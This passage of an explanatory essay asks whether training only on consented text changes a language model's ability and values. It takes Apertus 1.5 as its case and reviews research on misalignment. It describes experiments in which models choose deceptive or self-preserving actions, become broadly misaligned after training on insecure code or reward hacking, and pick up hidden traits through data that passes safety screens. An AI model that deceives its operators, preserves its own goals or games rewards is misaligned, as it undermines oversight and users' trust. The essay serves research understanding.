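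Qwen has well under half as many weights as Apertus but beats it on every test in the table, even on questions about Switzerland. The smaller Apertus 1.5 does better against models of its own size. It scored 87.1% on following instructions, the highest of seven models, ahead of a Qwen model at 84.3%.

Leading commercial models are further ahead, although the direct evidence is for version 1.0. Liip, a Swiss web agency, runs chatbots that answer the public's questions for cities, and scores their answers. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model* reports that 91.5% of Apertus 1.0's answers between January and June 2026 were acceptable, but only 40.2% met the stricter standard of being good. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reached 98.7% and 70.3% over the same months. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna reached 99.1% and 86.6%, but on only 216 answers.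 The models answered different questions from real users, so small differences mean little. The gap of 30 to 46 points in good answers is large, though version 1.5 has probably narrowed it.

Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Some users choose it for reasons other than test scores. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents to avoid relying on a commercial provider, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). In the same source, Imanol Schlag, who helps lead the project, says it does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models.

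### Consent, money and compute

The improvement from version 1.0 to version 1.5 is the best evidence against the idea that respecting opt-outs produces a weak model. The consent rules stayed the same, but the larger model's mathematics score rose from 27.8% to 52.9% and its programming score rose by 24 points. The gains must have come from other changes, such as additional training, better selection of permitted text and more elaborate post-training.

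Post-training alone had a large effect. Xu and colleagues tested the larger model after each stage, and its mathematics score rose from 38.0% after the first stage of post-training to 52.8% after the last. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, removing every opted-out site changed the average score by 0.3 points. The two figures come from models of very different sizes, but consent could explain most of the deficit only if post-training mattered much less than it appears to, or if opt-outs lowered scores far more at scale.

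Apertus also had less computing power than its commercial rivals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that pretraining the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about two-thirds of the 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. For version 1.5, the team still had permitted text left over, but it cut the larger model's additional training to half the planned number of tokens to free the computer for its next model.

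A comparison with OLMo shows that the training recipe matters too. With reasoning switched on, OLMo 3.1 scored 80.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and Apertus 1.5 scored 27.9%. OLMo 3.1 also comes from a non-profit and has fewer than half as many weights. The absence of text from newspapers and health sites that refuse crawlers is unlikely to explain a 52-point gap in competition mathematics.

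Training only on permitted data could still lower a model's performance more than Fan and colleagues measured, because they tested only web pages used in pretraining. Apertus also applies licence rules to its post-training data, where each exclusion could matter more, and leaves out material that other developers may use. No one has compared Apertus with and without those rules, or tested how the exclusions affect the model's values, as distinct from its scores.

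The Swiss team has also lacked the chats that OpenAI and Anthropic collect from their own users. Even if every user agreed to share their chats, a model with few users would have few to learn from. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, reports that Proton, a Swiss technology company, has put Apertus 1.5 into its assistant, which gives the researchers direct feedback from real use for the first time.

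A richer developer can license the text that opt-outs remove, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest this would be worthwhile for medical text. The developer could pretrain on permitted text and license a few medical publishers' archives for the final stage, instead of paying for the whole web. In the researchers' experiment, the missing medical text came to about 10 billion tokens from nine sites, few enough for a developer to negotiate with each.

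## Does the origin of training data decide a model's values?

Fan and colleagues tested their models' knowledge but not their values. Refusals to allow training could change a model's values if the people who refuse write differently from those who don't, as is the case among news sites.

### Who withdraws

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) sampled news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated by hand for accuracy. They chose 3,369 sites rated high for factual reporting and 710 rated low that the organisation classes as questionable or conspiracy sites. In 2025 they fetched each site's robots.txt from servers in seven regions and looked for 63 AI crawler names. Of the reputable sites that had a file, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on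 average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one.

Archived copies of the files show that 23% of reputable sites barred an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. That share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

Suppose that 90% of the news text on the web came from reputable sites and 10% from misinformation sites. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites blocked Common Crawl's CCBot. If every site held the same amount of text, a new crawl that obeyed these blocks would collect 46.5 of every 100 units of news text from reputable sites and 9.7 from misinformation sites. Misinformation would then make up 17% of the collected news instead of 10%, even though the amount of it would not grow.

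In practice the shift is probably smaller. When the researchers sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them, nearly the same rate despite the difference in their robots.txt files. The researchers did not check whether crawlers obeyed the files or examine any training corpus, and the ratings mostly cover English-language sites.

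For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues searched FineWeb, a corpus that Apertus also drew on, for pages from state-funded media. The State Media Monitor database rates how far governments control these outlets, and its 2025 ratings class the BBC as independent and Russia's RT as controlled. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last jump came in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and those from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out.

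The 93% depends partly on how the database classifies American broadcasters such as Voice of America, which it moved from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. But state media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. Li and colleagues did not measure state media's share of news pages.

Developers also filter what they collect, sometimes by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from the training data. One reason was a network of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into AI training data. Developers can exclude such text whether or not reputable publishers opt out, but where an opt-out is legally binding, they need a licence to use those publishers' news in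 its place.

### Adding documents about how AI behaves

The most direct evidence that training text shapes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment with text about AI. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users would reject, for example by deceiving them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on many stories about misaligned AI makes it more misaligned.

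The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, they used a list of banned terms to remove 9.3% of the main corpus, including most discussion of AI and hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and replaced it with other text from the corpus. The last two models were trained on the full web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which other AI models wrote as news reports, research papers, lectures and science fiction. In one set of documents, an AI system faced a difficult choice and misbehaved, while in the other it considered misbehaving and chose not to.

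The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as building a successor model that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly preserves the AI's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles. They held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents had not covered. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training:

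| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added, AI misbehaves | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added, AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The stories about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions that no document had covered. The stories about misbehaving AI had a small effect that did not carry over.

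A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The baseline's 45% and the 51% after the bad examples are both close to that, so neither shows a strong inclination. The fall to 9% shows a clear preference for the aligned action. The test may overstate how well the method works, because the training data included about 2,800 documents matching each article question, and choosing between two printed options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Training each model was expensive, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

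Removing text about AI also lowered the misalignment rate, but adding good examples did over twenty times as much per token. The filter removed about 50 billion tokens and lowered the rate by 14 points, while the good examples came to 5.5 billion tokens and lowered it by 36. The improvement from filtering is awkward for anyone who hopes that refusing to let a model train on their work will make it reflect their concerns. Judging by this result, if novelists and critics who write about dangerous AI all withdrew their work, a model might behave slightly better on this test.

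### Whether the effect survives later training

Developers post-train a model before they release it, which could erase what it learned earlier. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

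After post-training, the model trained on the bad examples was unexpectedly less misaligned than the baseline. The researchers suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen it often. If so, removing objectionable text from a corpus could sometimes make later correction harder.

Whether models trained on the good examples mattered more than when they did. After post-training, models that had seen the examples throughout initial training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen a tenth as many, all in the final 1% of initial training. A developer can therefore train an existing model further on such text. Adding the text lowered the average score on seven general tests by 2 to 4 points.

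Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a much less durable effect. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on roughly 2,500 synthetic reports and policy papers in which concern for animals led to good results. Another copy learned from a similar number of questions and answers on the same theme. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, scored by another AI model, the document-trained copy started far ahead. Its lead then disappeared as both copies trained on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

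| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The comparison favours the documents, which contained 5.12 million relevant tokens, against 0.19 million for the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh began with a model that was already an assistant, and they think this order of training may explain why their effect faded while that of Tice and colleagues lasted. The amount of text may also matter, because Tice and colleagues added about a thousand times as many tokens.

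Even so, training on just 5.12 million tokens, about 4,000 essays as long as the retired teacher's on plum trees, changed a finished model's answers on a moral subject, at least for a while. Its answers also showed more concern for humans, although the documents never mentioned them. But 4,000 essayists who withdrew their work from a corpus of trillions of tokens could not expect a similar effect, because their texts would be scattered across many subjects and mixed with everyone else's.

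### Removing a whole subject

Removing training data can have a large effect when it removes nearly everything on one subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They used a set of expert-written questions on related biology as a harmless stand-in, and removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus.

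The filtered model scored no better than chance when it judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. Its scores on unrelated knowledge and common sense did not fall. It also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Methods that suppress knowledge after training failed much sooner.

Fan and colleagues removed almost the same proportion of text as O'Brien and colleagues, but their model's score on medical questions fell by only about two points. O'Brien and colleagues removed text by subject, whoever had written it, whereas an opt-out removes text by owner and leaves the same facts on other sites.

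When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered model passages containing the missing knowledge, it used them well. A model would likewise be able to use a publisher's text if the publisher refused training but allowed grounding.

They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which may appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. These tendencies can emerge from many kinds of text. In other researchers' experiments, models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is a partial exception because it became less misaligned.

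### Small sets of examples with wide effects

A few thousand examples in post-training can also change behaviour far outside their subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. Another model, fine-tuned on equally insecure code that users had requested for a security class, did not become misaligned in this way. The first model therefore seems to have learned from the assistant's apparent intention to harm the user.

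Adding documents to the training data does not reliably prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports experiments on reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training by cheating instead of doing the task. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general. Prompts that described the cheating as acceptable kept misalignment close to the level in models that never cheated. Synthetic documents taught the model the same idea, which it defended in debate, but they did not give the same protection. Tice and colleagues' good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

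In one experiment, the origin of the data mattered more than its visible content. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not share a starting point. A developer who trains a model on text from a close relative may therefore pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

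Writers cannot use personal data stores, opt-outs or licences to control this material. They did not write the number sequences or the insecure code, and a developer can produce more at any time.

### Political leanings: from the web or from post-training?

Several studies have found that chatbots lean left on political questions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the cause in the training data of three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and used AI models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

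| Data | Share with a political leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Four pretraining datasets | 5.4% on average | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, ranked answers | 2.3% | 4.5 |

Ceron and colleagues also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides and grouped the answers into eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The positions in a model's training text had an average correlation of 0.88 with the positions it took, where 1 is perfect. OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training. The researchers conclude that pretraining establishes the leaning and post-training mostly strengthens it.

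Each of these correlations rests on only eight data points. The pretraining datasets also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen nearly as well as the one it was trained on. The result is compatible with the web shaping the models' politics, but Ceron and colleagues say that it shows association, not cause.

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained four pretrained models on example conversations, the first stage of post-training, and paused often to ask them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. One set of examples, WildChat, contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and the other, Alpaca, contains synthetic instructions and answers. Training on WildChat made a small Llama model much more neutral on immigration. The probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, mostly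 in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca made the model more supportive of immigration, with the probability of a supportive answer rising by 0.15.

The model probably learned its neutrality from GPT-3.5's answers, which often avoided taking sides, rather than from the questions written by the people who shared their chats.

Training on ranked answers, the next stage, usually changed little. The better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to express the same values, so the ranking doesn't push the model towards a different position. Some shifts were large, though. One method raised support on climate change by 0.27, and when Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that expressed different values, training on them could change the model's stance.

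Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their work doesn't contradict that of Ceron and colleagues. Both fit an account in which web data gives a model a default position, and the developer's examples can quickly change it if they favour a different one. On this account, OLMo 3's leaning looked constant throughout training because the developer's examples favoured the same position as the web data.

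### Why adding does more than removing

These experiments used different tests, so only the last three rows can be compared point for point:

| Change to the training text | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues removed sites that had opted out, on many subjects | 8% of tokens | Average of ten general tests changed by 0.3 points |
| O'Brien and colleagues removed one area of biology | 8.4% of documents | Knowledge of it fell to chance on one test |
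| Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI | 9.3% of the main corpus | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% |
| Tice and colleagues added stories of misbehaving AI | 1% | Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% |
| Tice and colleagues added stories of well-behaved AI | 1% | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% |

A small addition to a training corpus can do more than a large removal. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains 1,000 passages in which an AI system can either obey its operators or deceive them, and it obeys in half of them. The average pretraining penalty, −log p, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so the model learns to expect obedience half the time.

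| Change | Passages where the AI obeys | Passages where it deceives | Share that obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 8% of passages withdrawn evenly | 460 | 460 | 50% |
| 8% withdrawn, all of them about deception | 500 | 420 | 54% |
| Developer adds 5,000 passages about obedience | 5,500 | 500 | 92% |

Withdrawals don't change the share if the people who refuse resemble the people who stay. Even if every refusal came from one side, the share would move by only four points. To reach 92% by refusals alone, owners would have to withdraw 91% of the passages about deception. Training a real model involves more than counting passages, but the same asymmetry applies because owners can withdraw only what they have written, while a developer can generate as much text as it wants.

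The developer also decides at which stage of training to use the text. It can add examples late in training, where a small amount has a strong effect, or in post-training, where 6,000 examples were enough to change GPT-4o. Owners who opt out cannot choose what replaces their text. The main exception to the developer's control is chatbot conversations. Users can withhold these from post-training directly, but a developer can commission or generate substitutes for most of them.

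In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the 5.5 billion tokens that changed the models most came from other AI models. Those models had learned from human writing, but no particular person could have refused permission for the documents they generated. A model could therefore behave well or badly whether its corpus was built entirely on consent or ignored every refusal. Fairness is a good reason to respect people's consent, but consent is not a way to choose a model's values.

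Outsiders can also add text if they publish enough of it, as the pro-Russian network appears to have tried to do. If its articles averaged 1,000 tokens, it published 3.6 billion tokens in 2024, not much less than Tice and colleagues added. But that is about 0.02% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and the developer can delete it.

### Where mass refusal could still matter

Refusals have more effect where a few sources supply much of the text. State media make up 0.19% of the English pages in FineWeb, but a far larger share in some smaller languages. The following figures from Li and colleagues cover crawls up to 2024:

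| Language | State media, share of all pages | Of those, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |

If public broadcasters publishing in Scottish Gaelic opted out of training, a developer that honoured the opt-outs would lose about one page in sixteen in that language, probably including some of the best edited. If only the independent outlets opted out in Belarusian, all the remaining state-media text would come from government-controlled outlets. The Uyghur figure needs careful interpretation because the 2025 ratings count US-funded Radio Free Asia as controlled. The opt-outs that the Apertus team applied had little effect on most small languages, so such losses had not yet happened on a large scale by January 2025.

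Some evidence suggests that such a change in the mix would affect a model's answers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial chatbots gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models also favoured governments more in the languages of places with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues describe this international pattern as correlational, but they also ran an experiment. Li and colleagues report that further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

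*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models gave their most left-libertarian answers in English and more centrist or right-leaning ones in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. The makeup of the training text is one possible reason.

Members of a minority who withhold their writing from training, even for good reasons, could also lose some influence over how a model describes them. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages about a small religious community, 100 by its members and 900 by outsiders. If members withdrew 60 of theirs, their share would fall from 10% to 4.3%, and a model would learn about them almost entirely from other people. This is an inference from the experiments on AI stories, since none of these studies tested it on a human community.

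One side of a dispute may publish far more than the other. Li and colleagues collected English-language articles from state-controlled outlets and found 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. The Russian articles said that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, and the Ukrainian ones said that Russia had annexed it. If a few Ukrainian outlets refused to let their articles be used for training, the Russian version could be almost unopposed among the state media articles in the training data, though private news organisations and Wikipedia would still cover the dispute.

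Giving a model source documents with a question can produce a similar imbalance without any training. Li and colleagues asked four models who owned various disputed territories and gave them articles from state media. With the articles, the models' answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 set-ups and more often in 2. The answers differed most between languages when each question came with English-language articles from the country whose language it was asked in. The models were old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may weigh their sources better.

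Researchers could settle how much opt-outs affect a model's values by training one model with the refused text and another without it, then comparing their answers on contested questions in several languages. Nobody appears to have done this, but the Apertus team's published lists of blocked domains would let others try it on a small model.
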